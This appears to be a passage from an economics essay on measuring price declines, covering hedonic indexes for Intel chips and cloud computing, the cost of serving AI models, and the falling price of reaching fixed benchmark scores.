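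Griliches considered this a real fault in the US figures, since the accounts did not deflate the computer industry's inputs in the same way as its output. For components made in the United States, the error would largely cancel in the national total, because one domestic industry would get credit that belonged to another. But computer makers imported many of their components, and for those, the accounts counted the productivity growth of foreign chip factories as American.

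## Microprocessors and cloud computing: new products at unchanged list prices

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) producer price index for microprocessors, which tracks the prices that US producers charge, fell 48% a year between 2000 and 2004 but only 6% a year between 2009 and 2013. Economists often treat falling chip prices as a sign of advancing technology, so the slower decline suggested that progress had nearly stopped.

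Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, compared the index with the chips' performance and list prices. Performance on standard tests rose 41% a year in 2000–04 and was still rising 29% a year in 2004–13. The average list price of a new Intel desktop chip fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, with no slowdown towards the end. If better chips had become so expensive to develop that performance was no longer getting cheaper, the prices of new chips should have risen with their performance.

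### How the index missed the new chips

The official index was a matched-model index, so it depended on price changes for chips already on sale. In the early 2000s Intel, the dominant maker, cut the prices of its old chips as better ones came out. Every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, compared with about 60% of those introduced in 2004–09 and about 20% of those introduced in 2010–12.

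*Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) gives an example of how this affects an index. Intel introduced the i5-6400 chip at $182 in 2015 and its replacement, the i5-7400, at the same price in early 2017. The new chip had the same number of cores and the same power rating, but its base clock speed was 3.0 gigahertz (billion cycles per second) instead of 2.7. The price per gigahertz therefore fell 10%, but a matched-model index shows no change because neither chip's price changed.

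The practice of keeping list prices unchanged later became almost universal. From the second quarter of 2015 to the first quarter of 2018, no continuing chip in Adams and Sawyer's data changed price from one quarter to the next. Zhu finds the same mechanism in AI prices.

Byrne and his co-authors could not tell whether customers paid these unchanged prices, because Intel doesn't publish what it charges for each chip. Intel may have given larger discounts as a chip aged, so that the price paid fell while the list price stayed the same. Or it may have charged full price and sold fewer old chips as customers moved to better ones. In both cases, the old chip's list price is a poor guide to what buyers were paying for performance.

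### An index based on measured performance

The study has Intel's list prices for 373 desktop chips introduced between 2000 and 2013, but performance scores for only 177 of them. The scores came from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit that times computers on set tasks such as word processing and speech recognition. The chips with scores were more expensive on average than those without, but matched-model indexes for the two groups fell at nearly the same rate in 2009–13, 5% and 4% a year. So the missing scores probably don't explain the results.

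For each pair of neighbouring years, the researchers ran a time-dummy regression with the log of the SPEC score as the only measure of quality, and linked the results into an index. They preferred to use only the first four quarterly prices of each chip, because new chips are less likely to have large hidden discounts and their prices are more likely to apply to a substantial number of sales. Intel doesn't publish sales figures either, which the researchers could have used to give old chips less weight.

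| Average change per year | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, SPEC score, first four prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, SPEC score, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, specifications, first four prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

All the methods gave similar results while Intel was cutting the prices of old chips, but they diverged after it stopped. Over the four years to 2013, a price fall of 42% a year compounds to 89%, compared with a total fall of 22% in the official index.

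The second and third rows of the table show that a regression doesn't fully solve the problem if it gives every listed chip equal weight. In Adams and Sawyer's figures for late 2017, 12 new chips joined 79 continuing ones, at list prices about 27% lower than those of continuing chips with the same specifications and test score. Because the old listings outnumbered the new ones, a regression on all the listed chips found a price fall of only 2.6%, too small to distinguish from zero.

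Byrne and colleagues also added each chip's age to the regression. In the early years, older chips were cheaper than new ones with the same performance, and in the later years they were more expensive. The researchers took this as a sign of hidden discounts on old chips, though it would also happen if Intel had actually kept its prices unchanged.

### Why clock speed misled

The last row of the table uses technical specifications, as most earlier hedonic studies of computers did. For years clock speed had been a good guide to performance, because each new generation of chips could complete more cycles per second. Around 2004 the heat from faster chips became too hard to remove, so Intel stopped raising clock speeds. It put several cores, or copies of the processing unit, on each chip and improved their design. Performance kept rising, though more slowly.

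To see how this affected the index, the researchers multiplied the yearly change in each specification by its estimated value. Although the regression included the number of cores, the amount of fast memory on the chip and several other features, the implied quality of chips rose slowly from 2004 to 2010 and then not at all until 2013, much like clock speed. If the index is right, either chips had almost stopped improving or buyers placed little value on better performance. Cole and colleagues had faced a similar problem with IBM's computers in the 1980s, when they corrected instruction speeds for the number of instructions that a job required.

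### Objections to the 42% figure

BLS tested the new method on its own data. In *A new approach for quality adjusting PPI microprocessors*, Sawyer and So (2018) repeated the preferred regression for 2009–13 and found that quality-adjusted prices fell 45% a year. Like Byrne and colleagues, they measured quality with SPEC's "speed" score, which covers one task at a time. When they used SPEC's "rate" score, which covers many tasks at once, the fall was 30% a year, although Byrne and colleagues had reported very similar results from the two scores. With both scores and seven specifications, it was 9%. Sawyer and So also tried all 512 combinations of the nine variables and found an average fall of 14%, with the largest fall coming from the speed score alone.

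The speed score misses performance differences that the rate score captures. Three Intel chips in the BLS article had speed scores of 73, 71 and 72, but their prices were $117, $339 and $999. Their rate scores were 132, 183 and 328, mainly because the more expensive chips had more cores.

Kenneth Flamm, an economist at the University of Texas, made a related objection in *Measuring Moore's Law*. He simulated a market in which buyers care only about speed, and a regression on speed still gives the wrong answer. Half of the chips have a "turbo" feature that adds 200 units of speed but $2,000 to the production cost. In the second period, all chips run 500 units faster, and the price of a chip with given features falls by $10. Because the regression has no separate variable for turbo, it attributes some of that feature's cost to speed. It estimates that each unit of speed adds $4.13 to the price,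 but a unit gained from a faster clock adds only $4. It therefore predicts a price rise of $2,065 instead of $2,000, and counts the $65 difference as a price fall on top of the real $10. The estimated fall is $75, or 7.5 times the true one.

The chip regressions may have the same error, because their estimates of b were high. In 2009–13, a chip with twice the speed score cost six or seven times as much. If extra cores and memory accounted for part of the price difference, the regression overstated the value of each year's gain in speed.

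But the specification-based models also have problems. Sawyer and So favoured them because they explained 96% of the variation in prices, compared with 65% for the speed score alone. Such a model can explain price differences among 2012 chips without capturing what makes the 2013 chips better. Their nine-variable regression also implied that a higher speed score lowers the price. The only sensible explanation is that the variables overlap too much for the regression to separate their effects.

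Sawyer and So also cited a review website's estimate that performance improved only about 25% in total between 2011 and 2015. This is weaker evidence against the 42% figure than it seems, because the estimate starts in 2011 and nearly half of the 2009–13 decline, measured in logs, came between 2010 and 2011. The 42% figure is also an unreliable guide to a typical year, since the other three comparisons average about 32%.

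A simpler check uses scores at a fixed price. Adams and Sawyer report that the average PassMark score of Intel chips priced between $200 and $299 rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019, or about 11.5% a year. PassMark is a benchmark that uses all of a chip's cores. If price is proportional to the score, a given score became about 10% cheaper each year. If b is 2.6, as in the SPEC regressions, it became about 25% cheaper. So the official 6% was probably too low, but the same improvement in chips can imply very different price falls. Court's car index had changed little under different regressions, but for chips the choice of quality measure matters about as much as the decision to adjust for quality.

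Flamm also doubted that hidden discounts had grown, and found no break after 2006 in the relationship between Intel's list prices and retail prices. But retail buyers account for only about a fifth of Intel's sales by volume, and large computer makers may have had quite different terms. Byrne and colleagues mention a report that Intel's rebates to Dell totaled $4.3 billion in 2003–07.

BLS adopted part of the proposal in January 2018, when it began using a time-dummy regression for desktop chips in the official index (*PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes*, 2018). The regression covers two neighbouring quarters and always includes the PassMark score as a variable. An automatic procedure selects the other variables by testing how well each version predicts prices it was not fitted on. In the first official estimate, doubling the number of cores added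 58% to a chip's price, while doubling the PassMark score added about 12%, which was not statistically different from zero. The index therefore makes little quality adjustment for a better core design that raises the score without changing the specifications.

Sawyer and So calculated that with this method the old microprocessor index, which BLS stopped publishing in March 2015, would have fallen 39% in total instead of 31%. They concluded that the old index had understated price declines, "but not dramatically so". Their calculation adjusted only desktop chips, and they expected a larger difference if BLS also adjusted laptop and server chips.

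### Cloud computing

Cloud providers rent out virtual computers over the internet, for example by the hour, each with a certain amount of processing power, memory and storage. In November 2017 Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest provider, introduced a new generation of one of its virtual computers, which it said performed 14% better than the last at the same price. A matched-model index would miss this improvement, as it did with Intel's chips. The statisticians who compiled the official US index assumed that the price change between an old service and its replacement equalled the average change for similar services. If the prices of those similar services stayed the same, the official index missed the improvement too.

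*The Rise of Cloud Computing* (Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, 2018) built price indexes from quarterly AWS data for 2009–2016, using hedonic regressions for computing and databases and a matched-model index for storage. Prices of all three fell over the period, at double-digit annual rates from the start of 2014. Fortune (2016) reported that Deutsche Bank research also found that the prices of basic AWS services had fallen 10% to 20% a year since 2014. The paper's indexes don't cover the cost of moving data out of a cloud, which Fortune called "downright breathtaking".

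Coyle and Nguyen (2018) had too few observations for a regression in *Cloud Computing and National Accounting*, so they divided the prices of two sizes of AWS virtual computer available in the UK by the EC2 compute unit, Amazon's own measure of processing power. This method is simple, but it treats price as proportional to processing power and does not adjust for extra memory or storage.

In 2023 O'Bryan and Sawyer, two BLS economists, published experimental regressions that estimate a value for each of these features. They used quarterly list prices from AWS, Microsoft and Google between spring 2017 and spring 2019. In one of the AWS regressions, doubling the processing power added 36% to the hourly price and doubling the memory added 45%. The two methods can therefore give different price changes for the same product. If Amazon's 14% improvement had been entirely in processing power, dividing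 by compute units would show a 12% fall in price, and using the BLS regression's value would show a fall of about 6%.

The BLS models showed almost no change in quality-adjusted prices. For AWS, the estimated change was exactly zero in six of the eight quarterly comparisons. The other two showed a fall of about 3% and a rise of about 7%, neither statistically different from zero. Google changed neither its products nor its prices for most of the period.

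Cloud computing may still have been getting cheaper despite this result. The regressions gave every service on the price list equal weight, so an old generation that few customers still rented counted as much as its replacement. O'Bryan and Sawyer concluded that the choice of sample was critical, because all the price change came from services entering or leaving the market. They left weighting by revenue for future work.

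The measure of processing power was also weak. In the last three AWS comparisons, the regression implied that more compute units lowered the price. By 2021 Amazon had stopped publishing the unit, and the other two providers had never had one. The BLS economists substituted the specifications of the underlying chips and got similar price changes for AWS. This is a weak test of the substitute, because both versions showed almost no price change, and chip specifications had already proved unreliable when designs changed.

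All three studies used posted prices, which many customers don't pay. Rogers (2014), in *Cloud Price Index October 2014*, found that discounts could bring substantial savings. Large firms often negotiate their own contracts. Amazon also rents out virtual computers that it can take back at short notice, at "spot" prices that change over time. *Analyzing AWS Spot Instance Pricing*, by George, Wolski and colleagues, studies these prices. If customers always paid 70% of the list price, the indexes would still show the right rate of change. But if the typical discount grew from 10% to 30% while list prices stayed the same, customers would be paying 22% less and the indexes would show no fall.

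## Running the same AI model faster and more cheaply

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep running exactly the same model. Many companies run DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that in less than two months, software changes almost doubled the number of tokens per second that AMD's chips could produce with R1, at the same speed for each user. The weights stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from how the model was served.

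Price statisticians rarely get such a clean comparison. They had to estimate how much better each new Intel chip or Amazon virtual computer was than the one it replaced, whereas DeepSeek R1 had the same weights at both dates. The comparison is still imperfect, because customers also pay for speed and one common way of cutting costs can make the answers slightly worse.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

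In the first stage, called prefill, a model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each of them in the "KV cache", so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. In the next stage, called decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, but during decoding they mostly wait for data, because the chip has to fetch the weights and the request's whole cache from memory to produce each token.

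Suppose a system runs a model with 100 gigabytes (GB) of weights, one byte each, and its memory delivers 5,000 GB a second. Fetching the weights for each token takes 20 milliseconds, so a user gets at most 50 tokens a second. The arithmetic needs about two operations per weight, or 200 billion per token. If the system can do 2,000 trillion operations a second, this takes 0.1 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

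Batching uses this spare capacity by generating tokens for many requests in the same round. The system fetches the weights once per round and shares them among all the requests, but each request still needs its own cache:

time per round = (size of weights + requests × size of each cache) ÷ memory speed

If each cache takes up 1 GB and the system costs $10 an hour, decoding costs the following:

| Requests at once | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users | Cost per million tokens |
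|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 | 49.5 | $56.12 |
| 10 | 45.5 | 455 | $6.11 |
| 100 | 25 | 2,500 | $1.11 |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | $0.69 |

Processing ten requests at once instead of one cuts the cost per request by 89% and barely slows the answers. Going from 100 to 400 cuts it by another 38%, but each answer takes two and a half times as long. The cost of running the same model on the same chips therefore depends on how long customers are willing to wait.

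### Reusing, splitting and guessing

Servers can also keep a cache for later use. Each time a coding agent (a model that works through a programming job in many steps) takes a step, its prompt usually repeats the whole session so far. If the session is 100,000 tokens long and the new step adds 2,000, a server that has kept the cache needs to read only the 2,000. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes coding sessions in which more than 95% of the cached material could be reused.

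Finding space for all these caches is difficult. WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud provider, tested shared storage for old caches on a server with eight NVIDIA chips running 512 coding sessions at once. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) summarizes the results. When the server could use only the chips' own memory, 60% of its prefill work repeated calculations from earlier in the session. Adding the shared storage raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold and increased the share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds from 44% to 97%. Avoiding 60% of the prefill would explain at most a 2.5-fold gain, even if prefill were the server's only work. The rest may have come from fewer interruptions to decoding, since a chip that handles both prefill and decoding has to stop generating answers whenever a new prompt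 arrives.

To avoid these interruptions, operators can run prefill and decoding on separate groups of chips and tune each group for its task. This works best when users care more about a steady flow of tokens than a quick first token. When the first token matters more, keeping both stages on the same chips often works better. Patel and colleagues found that splitting the stages raised throughput per chip at almost every speed on NVIDIA systems. On AMD systems, it helped only with large batches and slow output per user, probably because the software was less mature.

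Speculative decoding speeds up a single user's answer. A small draft model, or an extra part of the main model, guesses the next few tokens. The main model then checks all the guesses in one round, which takes little longer than generating one token because most of the time is spent fetching the weights. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. If the draft model guesses three tokens and each has an 80% chance of being accepted, the average round produces 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 2.95 tokens. The net gain is smaller because guessing also takes time, and it shrinks further in large batches, where the chip has less spare computing capacity.

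### Lower precision and the quality of answers

None of the methods described so far changes the calculation that determines the answer. In speculative decoding, the rule for accepting guesses can ensure that each token is exactly as likely to appear as it would be without the draft model. Small differences still occur in practice because computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order, as happens when the batch size changes, can give a slightly different sum. Occasionally this changes which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer then differs too. There is no reason for these differences to make answers worse on average.

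Lowering the precision changes the model's calculations. Developers train most models with 16-bit numbers, and SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* uses 16-bit serving as the standard for judging the accuracy of lower-precision formats. Storing the weights in 8 bits halves the data the chip must fetch, and 4 bits halves it again. But a 4-bit number can take at most 16 values. The usual 4-bit format has only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives, so a weight of 2.4 becomes 2. To reduce this rounding error, engineers give each small group of weights its own scale factor. If the largest weight in a group is 0.03, a scale factor of 0.005 lets the format's top value, 6, represent it exactly.

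Whether the remaining errors matter depends on the model and the task, and a small loss is hard to detect. Suppose a model answers 80% of a 500-question test correctly. The standard error of that score, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is 1.8 percentage points, so a single run can't reliably detect a one-point loss. If two versions were tested on separate samples of questions, each would need about 12,800 questions for a one-point difference to be twice its standard error. Testing both versions on the same questions requires fewer, because variation in question difficulty largely cancels out.

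Numerical precision also affects comparisons between chips. Patel and colleagues found that NVIDIA's GB300 system produced up to 65 times as many tokens per chip as the older H100 when both used 8-bit numbers. It produced up to 100 times as many when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers and the H100 still used 8-bit numbers. The extra factor of about 1.5 counts as a serving gain only if the 4-bit answers are as good as the 8-bit ones.

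### Total throughput and speed for each user

MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures the trade-off in the batching table on real systems. A testing program sends requests over a network, as a customer's software would, and repeats the test with different numbers of simultaneous requests (MLCommons, 2026). Companies can retune their systems for each level of demand. The charts show only measured results, joined by steps instead of a smooth line, because performance can collapse between two measured points, for example if memory runs out.

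In November 2026 MLCommons published results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. Nexithon Technologies compares two of the runs:

| Requests at once | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user | Wait for first token (90% of requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | up to 9.2 seconds |
| 5 | 804 | 161 | up to 0.2 seconds |

The busy system produced 61 times as many tokens in total, but each of its users received them at a fifth of the speed. A 1,000-token answer takes about 31 seconds on the busy system and 6 seconds on the quiet one. These speeds are total throughput divided by the number of requests in progress, so they include the wait for the first token. Other benchmarks measure speed only from the first token onwards. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* defines both measures, which share the unit "tokens per second per user".

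Headline throughput figures are therefore almost useless for comparing systems. In an earlier round of the same benchmark, the cloud company CoreWeave reported 441,740 tokens a second from 68 chips of an older NVIDIA generation. That is nine times the Vera Rubin figure, but CoreWeave was serving 16,384 requests at once. It was also running DeepSeek R1, whereas NVIDIA (2026) presents its November results as a test of agents, whose conversation history grows with every step.

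"Goodput" makes such comparisons fairer by counting only the requests that meet set time limits. An operator might require the first token within half a second and each later token within 50 milliseconds, which is 20 tokens a second. The Vera Rubin run with five requests easily meets the first limit. In the run with 1,536, at least a tenth of the requests miss it by more than eight seconds. As demand grows, total throughput can keep rising after goodput starts to fall, because the system accepts more requests than it can finish on time.

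### Separating software from chips

InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, tests open-weight models on many kinds of chip. It publishes the exact commands used for each combination of chip, model, serving software and precision. It repeats a test when part of the setup changes, such as the software version, and keeps the old results. Comparing results from two dates for the same chip and model gives the gain from software, while comparing results from two chips on the same date gives the gain from hardware.

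Gains from software updates vary widely between chips. By February 2026, throughput on NVIDIA's B200 chip had doubled at some speeds since the previous October, while results for the older H200 had not changed in four months. Patel and colleagues explain that the H200's software had been close to the chip's theoretical limit from the start. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) reports that AMD's MI355X chip went from 192 to 3,660 tokens a second on the model Qwen3.5 between February and May, after three changes to an open-source program. Wing, an investment firm, uses this example to argue that a chip's performance depends heavily on the system around it. The 19-fold gain also suggests that the original software was using very little of the chip's capacity.

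AI systems now do some of this engineering. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes how the company's AI system, Maxwell, rewrote the serving software for a DeepSeek model on B200 chips. Maxwell's version reached three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used open-source program, and beat all comparable published results for the newer GB300. Lambda, a cloud company, reported much smaller throughput gains of 9% from a software update on the B200 and 29% from moving to the GB300.

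Analysts cannot always tell how much of an improvement came from software and how much from chips. Suppose an old chip produces 100 tokens a second with old software and 110 with new software, while a new chip produces 150 with the old software and 330 with the new. The total gain is 3.3-fold. If the operator replaces the chip first, the chip appears to contribute a factor of 1.5 and the software 2.2. If the operator replaces the software first, the software appears to contribute 1.1 and the chip 3. The geometric mean of the two results is 2.1 for the chip and 1.6 for the software. Price statisticians use the same method when early and late baskets of goods give different results, but the average does not show that the new software was written mainly for the new chip.

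Gains from better chips also depend on the speed users want. Patel and colleagues found that at 60 tokens a second for each user, a chip in NVIDIA's GB200 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an ordinary eight-chip server. The rack connects 72 chips with fast links, so it can spread a model and a large batch of requests over many of them. At 130 tokens a second, the batches were small enough for the eight-chip server, so the rack had almost no advantage in output and cost more per token.

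The same dependence helps explain some very large figures. At 75 tokens a second for each user, the GB200 rack produced up to 55 times as much output per chip as the H100. The invented system in the batching table can't exceed 50 tokens a second for any user, so its throughput at 75 is zero, and the ratio to any system that can reach 75 is infinite. Real chips don't have such a sharp limit, but as a chip approaches its maximum speed it can serve very few users at once, and the ratio to a faster chip becomes huge. The gain could be much smaller than 55 times for customers who would accept slower answers.

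Throughput per chip also doesn't account for the chip's cost. Nexithon Technologies quotes Amazon's figures for four NVIDIA chips. The most powerful, the H200, has about 3.8 times the throughput of the small L4 at 3.5 times the cost, which makes each token about 8% cheaper. The mid-range L40S has 2.5 times the L4's throughput at 1.7 times the cost, which makes each token 32% cheaper. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports a more than tenfold gain in throughput per watt over the previous generation. That gain matters most to operators who have run out of power for their data centers, but it doesn't imply a tenfold fall in cost.

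### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

The usual measure of AI computing capacity is the number of arithmetic operations that all installed chips can do per second. If memory limits decoding, this is a poor measure of how much AI the chips can run. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which Li (2026) presents in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index models how chips handle a fixed set of agent workloads, accounting for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. It expresses the result as the number of GB300 chips that could do the same work.

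By this measure, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although it does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. The connections between chips account for part of the difference. In a 72-chip rack, the GB300 has about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of the B300, which uses the same chip design in groups of eight.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) combined the index with chip sales data and found that the capacity of all chips sold rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The chips' raw 8-bit computing power rose 2.6-fold, so capacity per unit of computing power rose by about 77%. This increase occurred because newer chips made up a larger share of the total.

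In a simplified example with only two kinds of chip, the world starts the year with 60 H100-equivalents of computing power in H100s and 40 in GB300s. Each unit in GB300s has ten times the capacity of a unit in H100s (25 ÷ 2.5), so total capacity is 60 + 400 = 460. During the year, companies add 160 units, all in GB300s. Computing power rises 2.6-fold, from 100 to 260, while capacity rises about 4.5-fold, from 460 to 2,060. Once nearly all the chips are GB300s, the two measures grow at the same rate until the next generation arrives.

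The two measures differ in the same way as clock speed and test scores did for Intel's chips, once clock speed stopped being a good guide to performance. Epoch's index is the better measure of how much agent work the world's chips could do, but it relies on a model of chip performance and a particular set of workloads. Short questions with little history need less memory, so the GB300's advantage would probably be smaller for those. The 4.6-fold rise also covers capacity gains from all causes, including the purchase of more chips, so by itself it is weak evidence of how much cheaper each token became.

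### The price of speed

Companies now sell faster versions of their models separately. Anthropic offers a Fast mode in Claude Code, its coding agent. IntuitionLabs mentions an Ultrafast mode of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that produces up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. These chips are very large and have memory built in, which avoids much of the memory delay. If the fast and standard versions have the same weights and settings, the price difference is a market price for speed.

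A statistician can use this price to adjust an index for speed. Suppose the standard version of a model runs at 50 tokens a second and costs $10 per million tokens, and the fast version runs at 100 and costs $20. A year later, the standard version runs at 75 tokens a second and still costs $10. An index that ignores speed shows no change. In the first year, price rose in proportion to speed, so 75 tokens a second would have cost about $15. The speed-adjusted price has therefore fallen by a third.

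This probably overstates the benefit to most customers. Anyone who chose the standard version when both were on sale valued the doubled speed at less than the extra $10 per million tokens. A person waiting for a bug fix may gladly pay it, but a company that summarizes documents overnight gains almost nothing from faster answers. As in Rosen's market, the premium measures what the extra speed was worth to a buyer undecided between the two versions.

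The premium isn't a reliable measure of cost either. In the batching table, going from 10 to 25 tokens a second raises the cost by 60%, but going from 25 to 45.5 multiplies it by 5.5. The cost of extra speed depends on how close the system is to its limit, and the premium includes whatever markup the seller can get. A regression that assumes the same percentage premium for every doubling of speed would be wrong over most of that range.

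Open-weight models provide more price data because many companies serve the same weights at different speeds. Patel and colleagues looked at the companies selling DeepSeek R1 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and found that a typical one ran the model at about 35 tokens a second. Regressing these companies' prices on speed would hold the model constant. The regression would also need to control for precision, reliability and waiting time, because otherwise their effects on price would be counted as effects of speed.

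### A price index for frozen models

A matched-model index measures serving gains well if it tracks the price of the same weights at the same speed. It should track several speeds separately and weight them by spending, since a new system may help some customers much more than others. If a chip-hour in the GB200 rack cost the same as one in the ordinary B200 server, tokens served at 60 a second would become almost two-thirds cheaper, while tokens served at 130 a second would be no cheaper. With equal spending on both, the index would fall by about a third.

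Whoever publishes the index should also state whether it tracks costs or prices. InferenceX calculates cost per million tokens from what chips cost to own or rent, so it reflects software improvements immediately. Customers benefit only if the seller cuts its price or speeds up the service. Zhu's finding that older models' prices barely move suggests that sellers may keep much of the gain. Companies competing to host the same open-weight model should pass on more of it, so an index of their prices would track falling costs better than an index of one developer's list prices.

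An index of frozen models, like any matched-model index, leaves out the gains from new models. It also can't show when people use cheaper tokens to get better scores from longer answers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) argues that much benchmark progress has depended on spending more in this way.

The main risk is that the model changes while its name stays the same. If the weights are open, an auditor with server access can compare a fingerprint of the weights file with the original and record the precision. Customers of a closed model see only its name and its answers. The company could replace the weights, switch to a lower-precision number format or shorten the model's reasoning, and the saving would appear in a matched-model index as a pure price fall.

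Speed benchmarks may miss this. To keep runs comparable, InferenceX's agent test makes the server produce a fixed number of tokens, even where the model would have stopped earlier. It also replaces the text of the original coding sessions with synthetic text of the same length. Both choices make sense for timing chips, but the results can't show whether a modified model needs more tokens to finish a job, or how well a draft model would guess real code.

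An index of closed models therefore needs its own quality checks. Its compilers could keep a private set of several thousand questions and real tasks, and test each model on them with the same settings every time they collect prices. They should record both the share of correct answers and the number of tokens used, so that the index can track the price per task. If a model's accuracy has clearly changed, they should treat it as a new product from that date, even if its name stays the same.

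## The falling price of a fixed benchmark score

The fixed-score price includes the money a customer saves by switching to a newer, cheaper model, which an index of frozen models leaves out. To measure how fast this price falls, a researcher picks a benchmark score, finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, plots the logarithm of that model's price against time and fits a straight line. Unlike a hedonic regression, the method doesn't need to estimate what buyers pay for quality, because the score stays the same. A model that far exceeds the chosen score counts the same as one that barely reaches it.

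### The first estimates, per token

Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, applied the method to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In November 2021 the only public model to score 42 was OpenAI's GPT-3, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, reached that score at $0.06 per million tokens. The price of scoring 83 fell about 62-fold in the 20 months after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Appenzeller, who works at the investment firm a16z, summarized both trends as a tenfold fall per year.

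In 2025 Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI extended the method to six benchmarks and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, fell by a factor of 40 a year.

The published data show how few prices such rates depend on. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, and only five later models set a new low price for that score:

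| Model | Date | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 |

The price fell about 310-fold in the 21 months from the first data point to the last, or 26-fold a year. The fitted line gives 40-fold a year because it also uses the prices in between, and most of the decline happened in eleven weeks of early 2024. Because there are only six points and they lie far from a straight line, a conventional 95% confidence interval for the yearly fall runs from about 2-fold to about 800-fold.

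The 900-fold figure is based on an even shorter period. The price of achieving GPT-4o's score of 53% on the same exam fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 that December, a little over 60-fold in seven months. This becomes 900-fold a year only if the same pace continues for another five months. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines it found were also the most recent, so it was less clear that they would last.

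### From tokens to questions

These early estimates used the price per token, which is a poor guide to the cost of an answer when models reason at different lengths. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task and found that the model with the lower list price cost more to run in 21.8% of pairwise comparisons. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a 78% lower list price than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but its total cost was 22% higher, which implies it used more than five times as many tokens.

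Token prices can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost of reaching that score fell only threefold, because the price per token nearly tripled.

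Cottier and colleagues had checked their results for this problem. In a passage that the blog Simian Words quotes, they report that evaluation costs fell at similar rates to token prices in the six trends they examined. In the trend where the two rates differed most, one was 200-fold a year and the other was 400-fold. Both declines are very fast, but after one year they would give prices that differ by a factor of two.

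### The price of thought

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), published by Epoch AI in September 2026, tracks the cost per question of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman, working with Luke Emberson, finds that the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

Many models now come with several reasoning settings, so a single model can reach different scores at different costs. Huxiu's *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the report, explains how the researchers dealt with this. They drew a curve for each model, showing how its score rises with its budget, and overlaid the curves. The lowest cost at each score forms the frontier. An invented example with two models shows why this matters:

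| Cost per question | Score of old model | Score of new, small model |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 60 | 70 |
| $0.05 | 70 | 74 |
| $0.20 | 76 | 75 |

The price of a score of 70 has fallen fivefold, from $0.05 to $0.01. If the researcher had tested the old model only at its highest setting, the price would appear to have fallen 20-fold. The price of a score of 76 hasn't changed, since only the old model reaches it. Early models had no reasoning settings, so each is a single point on the frontier, and the lowest price for scores between those points is less certain.

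Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give separate results by subject and by the age of the score:

| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13-fold |
| Game puzzles | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| Any score, when a model first reaches it | 66% | 75-fold |
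| The same score, two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

The last two rows show that prices fall very fast just after a model first reaches a score, then more slowly, which explains much of the disagreement between earlier estimates. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors and better technology bring the price down. They describe the later rate as half the initial one, which is true in percentage terms, but it is closer to a third in logs.

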